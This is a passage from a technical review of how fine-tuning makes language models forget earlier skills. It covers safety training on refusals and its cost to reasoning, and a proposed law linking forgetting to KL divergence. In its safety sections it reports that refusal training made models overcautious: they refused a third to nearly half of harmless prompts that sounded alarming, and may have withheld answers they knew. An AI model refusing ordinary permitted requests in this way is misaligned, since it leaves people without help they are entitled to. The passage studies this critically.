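DirectRefusal contains almost no reasoning, so the model may have stopped working through problems that it could still solve. The DeepSeek model's results on GPQA are consistent with this explanation. Its accuracy rose from 40.4% to 55.6% with reasoning training and returned to 40.4% after DirectRefusal. s1.1-32B fell below its starting point, but that could also happen without any loss of skill. An ordinary instruct model shows some working, so a model that has learned to answer after one line of thought could do worse.

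Huang and colleagues did not measure how long the models reasoned on the mathematics problems. They printed the reasoning for only one prompt, a request for a Spanish swear word. The original model wrote roughly 900 words of reasoning and the SafeChain version roughly 500.

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have a model write its own safety training data. For a harmful prompt, they tell the model in an added instruction that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then reasons and refuses in its own words. It answers harmless prompts as usual. A separate classifier discards unsafe answers, and they train the model on the rest without the added instruction.

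Lee and colleagues tested whether the reasoning in the refusals matters by deleting it while keeping the long reasoning in the harmless answers. Qwen3-4B averaged 77.2% on four reasoning tests after training on the complete data and 57.8% after training on the data with shortened refusals. A wholesale loss of the skill seems unlikely, because the model still practised long reasoning on answers it had written itself. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilized its reasoning, but they note that the experiment does not isolate the cause.

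A simple calculation shows how much a change of habit could explain. If a model skips its reasoning on a share q of the problems,

accuracy = (1 − q) · (accuracy with reasoning) + q · (accuracy without)

If Qwen3-4B scored 77.2% with reasoning and a hypothetical 40% without it, skipping the reasoning on 52% of problems would lower its average to about 57.8% with no loss of skill. To test this explanation directly, researchers could count how often the trained model skips its reasoning and score the answers with and without reasoning separately. They could also give the model the opening lines of a long solution and check whether it continues as well as it did before training.

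The damage was much smaller in other models. Removing the reasoning from refusals lowered the average from 67.6% to 64.1% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and from 44.0% to 42.0% in Qwen3-0.6B.

Training on short refusals does not always harm reasoning, either. Lee and colleagues also trained models on DirectRefusal, but they used LoRA, whereas Huang and colleagues had updated every weight. Qwen3-4B's reasoning average fell only from 74.5% to 74.3%, and Qwen3-8B's rose by about two points. The same training did make the models overcautious. They refused 32% and 38%, respectively, of harmless prompts that merely sounded alarming, up from less than 1%.

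Training on 1,000 one-line refusals had surprisingly little effect on Qwen3-4B, given that deleting the reasoning from its own refusals lowered its score by 19 points. The difference may be due to the amount of training, since the self-written data drew on a pool of about 40,000 prompts and the model took many times more training steps. The shortened refusals also had no reasoning, whereas DirectRefusal keeps one line.

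*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that SFT on refusals with LoRA made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their reasoning stayed close to its original level on four tests of mathematics, science and programming. Rank-one updates, the smallest that LoRA allows, gave the best balance between safety and reasoning. Learning to refuse therefore seems to need only a very small change to the weights, and much of the damage from full fine-tuning may come from changes that safety does not require. LoRA does not always work this well, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues' Llama model shows.

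*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training examples with short or template-based reasoning made models about as safe as examples with long reasoning did, so long reasoning may not be necessary for safety. A developer who keeps reasoning in refusals may do so mainly to protect other abilities.

### Safety data that the model writes itself

SafeChain also lowered accuracy in several models, so the habit of reasoning at length cannot be the whole explanation. Its long answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Lee and colleagues compared them with answers that each model generated itself, which may do less damage because they are closer to the model's usual output. The "unsafe" score below averages the rates of harmful answers on three tests and the rate of refusals on harmless prompts, so lower is better.

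| Model | Reasoning: before | SafeChain | Own answers | Unsafe: before | SafeChain | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | 39.9 | 44.0 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 60.9 | 64.4 | 35.3 | 37.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 22.6 | 31.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 19.6 | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 | 64.1 | 67.6 | 39.1 | 33.7 | 19.1 |

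When trained on their own answers, the models became much safer, and their reasoning scores fell by at most one point. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also stayed within half a point of their original reasoning scores. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning average fell by 22.6 points when it was trained on safety answers from the similarly sized DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, so the size of the other model did not explain the damage from outside answers.

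The gains in the larger models deserve some suspicion. Qwen3-8B scored 50.7% on GPQA before safety training and between 57.8% and 61.2% after each of the six kinds that Lee and colleagues tried. One of these, DirectRefusal, trains on one-line refusals, which cannot have taught the model science. The original model was probably losing points for some other reason, such as the form of its answers, that all six kinds of training happened to correct. Such an improvement could hide a real loss of skill when both affect the same average score.

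The method also needs a model that can already recognize harm and refuse when told to. Lee and colleagues warn that it may not work on a base model without earlier safety training.

### Reinforcement learning on safety rewards

All of these reasoning experiments used SFT. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that safety SFT often lowered scores on GPQA and AIME, and that reinforcement learning balanced safety and reasoning better. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO and a safety reward. The model's average reasoning score rose slightly, from 45.0% to 45.7%, but its unsafe score was 37.0, worse than the 29.7 it reached when trained with its own written answers.

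Sun, Liu and colleagues' method, SAVeR², replaces the single safety reward with four. A grading model checks that the reasoning assesses whether the request is harmful, that the whole response is free of harmful content, that the reasoning and the answer agree, and that any refusal offers useful advice. The training also rewards correct answers to problems from mathematics, programming and other subjects, and it includes the correction for gradient conflict.

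The table compares three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models before and after different kinds of safety training. STAR-1 is SFT on 1,000 safety answers with reasoning from a larger model. The first figure in each cell is the average over five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, and the second is MMLU alone.

| Model size | Before | STAR-1 | GRPO, one safety reward | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
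| 1.5 billion | 45.9 / 41.4 | 43.5 / 38.1 | 44.2 / 38.0 | 47.4 / 40.0 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 / 48.6 | 61.5 / 43.9 | 61.8 / 43.9 | 64.8 / 50.4 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 / 67.7 | 68.7 / 65.9 | 72.5 / 64.6 | 73.8 / 64.6 |

Reinforcement learning with a single safety reward still lowered average scores by up to four points, so using reinforcement learning instead of SFT does not prevent the loss. SAVeR² kept the averages roughly steady. Part of that stability came from new learning, since the safety training included mathematics and programming problems. Trained without them, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 50 of 166 programming problems instead of 56.

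Although the averages held steady, some scores fell on MMLU, the test here that depends most on pretrained knowledge. The 14-billion-parameter model lost three points with SAVeR², as many as with the single reward. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Another reinforcement learning method, Alpha-Align, lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 67.7% to 51.1%.

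Some of these losses could come from the model withholding answers it still knows. MMLU includes questions on virology and computer security, which an overcautious model might decline to answer even when it knows the right option. After SAVeR² training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 48% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, up from 5%. This appears to be the same version whose general results are in the table, since the safety scores are identical. Extra training on harmless prompts reduced the refusals to 22%.

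## Distance from the original model as a predictor of forgetting

Reinforcement learning did less damage than SFT in several of the safety experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that, whatever the training method, the further a model's answers on the new task move from the answers it used to give, the more it forgets elsewhere. On this account, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes the answers less. Here the "old model" is the model just before the new training, and the "new model" is the result. Most of the old models in these experiments were already chat models, so the skills at risk come partly from pretraining and partly from alignment training.

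### Equal gains, unequal losses

Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each task, they trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO on the same prompts. GRPO's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry, and they kept only answers that reached the right result.

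How much a model learns and forgets depends on settings such as the learning rate, so comparing one SFT run with one GRPO run would reveal little about the methods. The researchers trained dozens of models with each method and traced each method's best retention at each level of accuracy on the new task. They measured retention on six benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, TruthfulQA for resistance to popular misconceptions, MMLU for academic and professional knowledge, IFEval for instruction following, and HumanEval for programming.

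As accuracy on the new task rose, the older scores barely changed with GRPO but fell with SFT. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task with SFT came with a steep drop in the older scores. In chemistry and tool use, SFT did little harm at first, but the older scores dropped quickly as the models approached their highest accuracy.

A change in answer format could explain some of this, so the researchers also compared how the models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs. They measured whether the same paragraphs had similar activations before and after fine-tuning, with a score of 1 meaning the pattern was unchanged. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after GRPO and 0.56 after SFT. SFT had therefore changed more than the form of the answers, although this does not show that it erased any particular fact.

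### The proposed law

The proposed law is that forgetting depends on

average over new-task prompts x of KL( old(·|x) ‖ new(·|x) )

This direction gives the most weight to answers that the old model often gave. Computing it requires no data from the old tasks, which makes it practical for language models.

Testing the law requires hundreds of training runs, which take a lot of compute with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a small three-layer network instead. They first trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. For the digits, the network only had to get the parity right, so any even label counted as correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

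Because every digit has five correct labels, networks that give different answers can all be perfectly accurate. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another split the even digits at random between 0 and 4 and the odd digits between 1 and 5. GRPO rewarded any label of the right parity. If the old network gave the five correct labels equal probability, always answering 0 to even digits would give a KL(new‖old) of ln 5, or about 1.6. Splitting the answers equally between 0 and 4 would give about 0.9, and keeping the original probabilities would give zero.

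The two SFT versions had different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(old‖new), the runs from both versions and from GRPO fell on one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well.

| Change from old to new network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
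| KL(new‖old) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the output distributions | 0.80 |
| Squared weight changes, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The difference between the two directions of KL is small, and this experiment is weak evidence for preferring one over the other. The importance-weighted measure predicted forgetting only weakly, which is notable because it resembles the penalty in elastic weight consolidation. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that better-chosen settings remove much of SFT's disadvantage. They likewise found that the distance the weights moved did not separate runs with severe forgetting from the rest.

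In the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the fit's errors average zero. That average does little to support their explanation, because the errors of an ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term always average zero.

### Several ways to be right

Suppose an old model gives three correct answers to a question probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and gives a wrong answer the remaining 0.50. Training could make it always right by doubling the three correct probabilities, or by teaching it to give only the third answer. In the first case,

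KL(new‖old) = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.30) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.15) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

In the second, it is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. Both models are perfectly accurate, but the second is more than four times as far from the old model.

The law uses the other direction, KL(old‖new), which is infinite in both cases because the new model gives zero probability to a wrong answer that the old model often gave. It is finite for a new model that is right 99% of the time.

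| New model | Correct answers | Wrong answer | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled, always right | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Third answer only | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.00 | infinite |
| Rescaled, 99% right | 0.594, 0.297, 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Mostly third answer, 99% right | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 0.01 | 2.78 | 3.23 |

Rescaling is the closest solution in either direction. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a formula that shows why for the law's direction. If the old model is right with probability z and the new one with probability a,

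KL(old‖new) = z ln(z/a) + (1−z) ln((1−z)/(1−a)) + z · KL(old‖new among right answers) + (1−z) · KL(old‖new among wrong answers)

The first two terms give the distance that any method must move to reach the higher success rate, 1.61 in the example. The other two are zero if training keeps the old proportions within each group of answers. Concentrating on the third answer adds 1.62 to the distance. The paper then predicts more forgetting from this extra distance, but it assumes the law there and does not test it.

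Shenfeld and colleagues used the digit network to test whether the extra distance matters. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the old network's output and drew SFT labels from it. They define "closest" by KL(old‖new), which has the same problem with infinity as above, but rescaling is the limit of the best solutions as the permitted error rate shrinks to zero. SFT on these labels forgot less than GRPO at the same accuracy. In another test, they used SFT to train a network on the outputs of one already trained by reinforcement learning, and the new network matched the first one's accuracy on both digits and clothing. At least in this small network, then, the choice of labels made the difference, and SFT has no inherent tendency to forget more.

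### On-policy samples or negative examples?

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could keep KL small. It trains on the model's own current answers, and it makes the wrong ones less likely. Other researchers had attributed its better retention to training on these wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry task to separate the effects of the two differences.

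| | No negative examples | With negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Answers collected beforehand from other sources | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones. SimPO, a relative of DPO, compares a correct answer from the SFT data with a wrong answer from another model. 1–0 REINFORCE retained older skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. The two on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy as the offline methods with a smaller KL divergence from the original model, so negative examples did not account for the better retention. The comparison used a single task, and it cannot separate the effect of fixing answers in advance from the effect of taking them from other models.

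### Why policy gradients stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and GRPO converge to whichever always-correct model has the smallest KL(new‖old). The proof treats training as a repetition of two steps.

1. Sample answers from the current model and discard the wrong ones. The answers that remain follow a distribution q, which is the current model rescaled over the correct answers. Among all distributions that are always right, q has the smallest KL(q‖current).
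2. Adjust the model to fit q, by minimizing KL(q‖model) over all the models that the weights can represent.

A known result about alternating steps of this kind then shows that the process ends at the correct model closest to the starting point, not just the one closest to the previous step's model. The result requires a finite set of possible answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a family of models that includes one that is always correct. The family must also have the geometry of an exponential family, and each fitting step must be exact or have errors with a finite sum.

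The researchers acknowledge that neural networks generally lack this geometry. The assumptions also conflict if taken literally. They require every model in the family to give every answer some probability, so no model can always be right unless the family also includes its limits.

Real training also differs from this account in the fitting step, because it takes a small gradient step and does not fit q exactly. Suppose the model in the example has one adjustable logit per answer and follows the exact policy gradient. Each correct answer's logit then rises at a rate proportional to that answer's probability, so the most likely correct answer pulls ahead of the others. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, the three correct answers have probabilities of about 0.88, 0.09 and 0.02. KL(new‖old) is then about 0.84 and KL(old‖new) about 1.75, compared with 0.64 and 1.61 for rescaling.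 The policy gradient ends up near the closest solution but not at it, which may partly explain why ideal SFT labels beat GRPO in the digit network.

Even where the theorem holds, it concerns only the distance on the new task and does not establish that a smaller distance means less forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to its ability to move one part of a distribution without taking probability from the rest.

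### Does the law hold elsewhere?

Chen and colleagues also tested the law on two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and estimated KL(old‖new) from 100 examples of the new task. Each cell below gives the KL and then the average points lost on other tasks.

| Model and new task | SFT on the old model's own right answers | SFT on a larger model's right answers | GRPO |
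|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. Over the whole table, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52.

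The figures are especially hard to compare between tasks. Llama lost nothing on average at a KL of 70.6 on Countdown, while Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 on MMLU. Values in the hundreds presumably sum the divergence over every token of a long answer, so answer length could explain part of the difference. But a developer can't use the table to tell in advance whether a KL of 50 is dangerous.

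Training on targets close to the original model does not guarantee that the model stays close to it. In the first SFT column, Llama was trained on correct answers sampled from the original model, which are draws from its rescaled distribution, as the ideal digit labels were. Yet it ended up with a KL of 39.3 on MMLU, nearly ten times GRPO's. Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt, and a model that memorizes those answers moves far from the distribution that produced them.

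Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law on models that were learning facts from documents. They used one set of 5,000 invented news passages about changes in the world and another of 3,226 biomedical documents. They trained each model by six methods, measured the KL per token between the old and new models on the training data, and correlated this KL with the points lost on two older tests. They did not specify the direction of the KL.

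| Model | Documents | Correlation with loss on IFEval | Correlation with loss on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the news passages, higher KL was associated with more forgetting. On the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. Padmanabhan and colleagues take this as a challenge to the law but warn that each correlation is based on six runs. With six runs, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. A measured correlation of +0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.9. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting, so there was less to predict. These results fail to confirm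 the law in a new setting, but there are too few runs to refute it.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides more favourable evidence and is closer to the concerns of alignment. The researchers fine-tuned RLHF-trained models on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. As the KL divergence per token from the RLHF model grew, both safety and helpfulness scores fell.

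Other measures of distance can fail to predict forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares a model after SFT with a student model that learned from a teacher's predictions on the student's own answers. By maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of the distance between two sets of outputs, the two models had drifted almost equally, at 0.01093 and 0.01092. But the SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance, while the student retained 95%. KL might have distinguished them, since it was also the best of the output measures in the digit experiment.

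A single number per run also cannot explain why some skills decline more than others. Qwen2.5-7B lost 25 points on MATH but only 1.4 on BIG-Bench Hard after Padmanabhan and colleagues trained it on the news passages by ordinary fine-tuning. In general, the skills that alignment and other post-training had improved most also declined most, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.98 in the four models tested. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its base version. If so, a large KL from a chat model may partly measure the loss of what chat training added, while most of the model's pretrained knowledge remains.

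### Cause or accompaniment?

On the old task's own prompts, KL and forgetting are closely tied by definition. Suppose the old model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers. The new model's average loss is then higher than the old model's by

Σ old(y) · ln(1/new(y)) − Σ old(y) · ln(1/old(y)) = KL(old‖new)

So if forgetting is measured as the rise in this loss, it equals the KL, as *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) points out. For accuracy, the KL only gives an upper limit on the change. *TMS* (2026) proves that if scores run from 0 to 1, the average score on an old task can change by at most the average of √(2 · KL(new‖old)) over the task's prompts. For example, if the KL is 0.005 on every prompt, the score can change by at most 10 percentage points.

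These results all need prompts from the old task, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on the new task. Their law therefore depends on an empirical claim that distance on the new task and distance on the old task rise together. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that controlling a model's output on new data can prevent forgetting only when those data are close enough to the old data. The KL penalty in RLHF has the same weakness.

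KL on the new task cannot be the whole cause of forgetting. Suppose the new task is chemistry. Someone could edit a model so that it mistranslates French but answers every chemistry question exactly as before. The model would then have severe forgetting with zero KL on chemistry. Ordinary training does not make such selective changes, because both tasks use the same weights. An update that greatly alters the chemistry answers will usually disturb French as well, in which case the update causes both the KL and the forgetting.

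Shenfeld and colleagues' measurements of single training steps in the digit network fit this reading. Steps that changed the digit outputs more, measured by KL divergence, also tended to point closer to the direction that raises the loss on clothing. This is only a correlation, and the researchers say they still cannot explain how a shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

The experiment with ideal labels is the best evidence that distance plays a causal role, since the researchers deliberately changed the target distribution and forgetting fell. But changing the labels also changes the updates. In the example with three correct answers, the gradient on the logits is the old probabilities minus the target ones. Its length is about 0.60 when the target is the rescaled distribution and about 1.12 when the target is the third answer alone, so training towards that unlikely answer starts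 with a gradient almost twice as large. The ideal labels could therefore have reduced forgetting through smaller updates as much as through the shorter distance.

A KL penalty is a more direct intervention, and its results are mixed. Padmanabhan and colleagues added one to fine-tuning on the news passages. It cut the drop in MATH score from 13 points to 1 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 25 points to 22 in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B lost slightly more on IFEval with the penalty than without it. They do not report how much the penalty reduced KL, so it may have been too weak in the larger models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. This is not strong evidence against a causal role for distance either, because GRPO can stay close to the original model without a penalty.

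The correlation can also reverse without contradicting the law. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a system that learns 15 tasks in turn and merges each set of changes into a shared component, giving less weight to changes that produced a larger KL. For the 11 tasks that joined an existing component, forgetting fell as KL rose, with a rank correlation of −0.65. The task with the largest KL, 1.83, was merged with a weight of 0.25 and did not harm earlier tasks. The system measured KL before merging, but forgetting rose with the share of each change that it kept.

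KL on the new data might miss some forgetting. In the artificial grammar experiment in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, the model's representations of the deleted rules deteriorated even when Luo and colleagues stopped the loss from suppressing those rules further. They did not measure KL, but the model's output on the fine-tuning data probably changed little while the old representations decayed.

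## Training on the model's own outputs or on outside answers

Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT mainly because the model trains on answers it has just written itself.

They also trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on the same three tasks as the two small models whose KL divergence they measured. They compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT, one on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the other, which they call Self-SFT, on correct answers that each model had written before its training began.

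The table covers the two larger models. Each cell shows the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. Unlike GRPO, REINFORCE does not score each answer relative to a group of answers.

| Model and trained task | SFT on the larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
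| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO forgot less than SFT in all six rows, including the three where it gained more, so its better retention was not simply a result of learning less. Some of the damage from SFT looks like the model applying its training task to unrelated requests. The Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. A score of zero would be consistent with the model treating every request as a number puzzle, though the win rate alone cannot confirm that.

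### Fresh answers and stale ones

Self-SFT forgot much more than GRPO at similar gains, so it is not enough for the model to have written the answers at some earlier point. A short calculation suggests why. Write π(y) for the probability the model gives to an answer y, and π(R) for the total probability of all the right answers. If the model samples answers and trains only on the right ones, the average gradient is

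average of ∇ log π(y) over the right answers = ∇ log π(R)

On average, the update therefore only increases π(R), the probability of a right answer, and it shrinks as π(R) approaches 1. This is true only while the answers come from the current model. Training on a stored set of answers keeps making their particular wordings more likely, even once the model is always right.

Chen and colleagues tested a compromise, Iterative-SFT, in which the model generates new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts. With two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Iterative-SFT used a larger number of distinct answers than Self-SFT, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the answers have to come from the current model or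 only have to be varied. A control that drew new answers from the original model on every pass would settle this.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, reached nearly the same procedure by simplifying GRPO. They removed its KL penalty and the division by the group's standard deviation, and rewarded only correct answers below a length limit. These changes reduced GRPO to SFT on the model's own freshly generated answers, keeping only those that earned the reward. The method cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy on five mathematics tests went from 59.0% to 59.9%. All five tests were close to the training task, so the results are weak evidence about retention elsewhere.

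### SFT and reinforcement learning as two directions of KL

Chen and colleagues explain the role of fresh answers through the two directions of KL divergence, here measured between the model π and an ideal model π\*. SFT on answers drawn from π\* minimizes

−Σ π\*(y) log π(y) = KL(π\*‖π) + H(π\*)

where H(π\*), the entropy of the ideal model, does not depend on the weights being trained. SFT therefore minimizes KL(π\*‖π), the "forward" direction.

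Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes

J = average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the original model and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible model for this objective is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J = −β · KL(π‖π\*) + β log Z

Since Z does not depend on π, maximizing J means minimizing the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π\*). Chen and colleagues used β = 0.05, so the ideal model π\* multiplies the original weight of each right answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million, before rescaling. Unless right answers were extremely rare, π\* is almost exactly the original model restricted to its right answers and rescaled.

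The derivation depends on the penalty, but most of Chen and colleagues' models retained about as much knowledge without it, so the penalty cannot be the main reason for retention. The sampling is a more likely reason, since it tends to keep a model close to the original even without a penalty.

### One peak or two

SFT was worse at keeping old behaviour, although it would usually be expected to be better because it minimizes forward KL, which penalizes a model for missing any part of the target. Chen and colleagues used a simulation to find out when this expectation fails.

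The model outputs positions on a line. The ideal distribution has an old peak at −3 with 75% of the probability and a new peak at 3.5 with the other 25%. Forward-KL training samples only from the new peak, as SFT on a new task would, while reverse-KL training samples from the model. Forgetting is how much overlap with the old peak the model has lost when its overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9.

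When the model was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old peak to reach the new one. Forward KL stretched the curve over both peaks and lost 0.64 of the old overlap, while reverse KL lost 0.70. Reverse KL preserved more when the model had two curves, one near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5. It moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the old one largely intact, while forward KL took probability from the old curve to cover the new peak and lost 0.12 of the old overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the second case because it already has many kinds of behaviour.

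Reverse KL also began to forget when the new peak was moved further from the spare curve, from a distance of 3 to between 4 and 6. Forward KL needed a learning rate fifteen times higher than reverse KL did to learn the new peak.

There is also some doubt about which target was used with reverse KL. The paper's main text gives the new peak as the target, but its appendix gives the full distribution with both peaks. Neither target explains both simulations. If the target included both peaks, a single curve already on the larger one would hardly leave it, and if the target were the new peak alone, two curves would both move there. If the target changed between the simulations, the number of curves was not the only difference between them.

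### Keeping a behaviour without using it

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) turned the two-peak picture into a theory in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. Their model produces old behaviour with probability b and new behaviour with probability 1 − b. They distinguish "mass forgetting", in which b falls to zero, from "old-component drift", in which the old behaviour itself becomes distorted.

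If old and new outputs never overlap, the loss for SFT on new data alone is

ln(1/(1 − b)) + error in the new behaviour

The first term is 1.39 when b is 0.75, 0.69 when b is 0.5 and zero when b is zero. Training can always lower the loss by making the old behaviour rarer, so it drives b to zero even if the model reproduces that behaviour perfectly. The model forgets the behaviour only in the sense that it stops using the old component, which remains intact.

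For reverse KL, the ideal distribution keeps a share a of old behaviour, and the corresponding term is

b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

This is lowest when b equals a, so the old behaviour remains. When the two behaviours overlap, the pressure to distort the old one is limited by a factor of exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. That factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

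The comparison gives reverse KL an advantage unrelated to its direction, because its target is assumed to include the old behaviour, while the SFT data contain none of it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if a fraction of the SFT data shows the old behaviour, SFT retains exactly that fraction. Reverse KL can also fail by chance. If the old behaviour has fallen to 1% of the model's outputs, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing no example of it, and the update then resembles training on new data only. If each sample has a 10% chance of being replaced by an old example, the chance of a batch with none falls to about 0.06%.

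This theory also leaves out prompts. A request to translate French and a question about chemistry have separate distributions of answers, so making chemistry answers more likely doesn't necessarily make translations less likely. The theory fits best when the model spreads probability over several tasks that a prompt might call for, as in Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's account of forgetting.

### Learning the teacher's style

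The theory does not explain how correct answers to new questions could make a model wrong about old ones. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, propose that SFT causes these errors by teaching style along with content. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2 and would earn the same reward for correctness, but SFT on answers from a teacher who always writes "four" trains the model to prefer that wording.

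Their model is a linear classifier that scores every possible reply and outputs the highest-scoring one. Each score is the sum of a part for the reply's meaning and a part for its style.

| Reply | Score before | Change in style score | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "nope" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "yes" | 0.4 | +0.9 | 1.3 |
| "yep" | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

New training with a teacher who strongly prefers "yes" to "yep" has made the model answer the old question wrongly. The average score for each meaning has not changed and is still higher for the right answer, so removing the learned style would restore the right answer.

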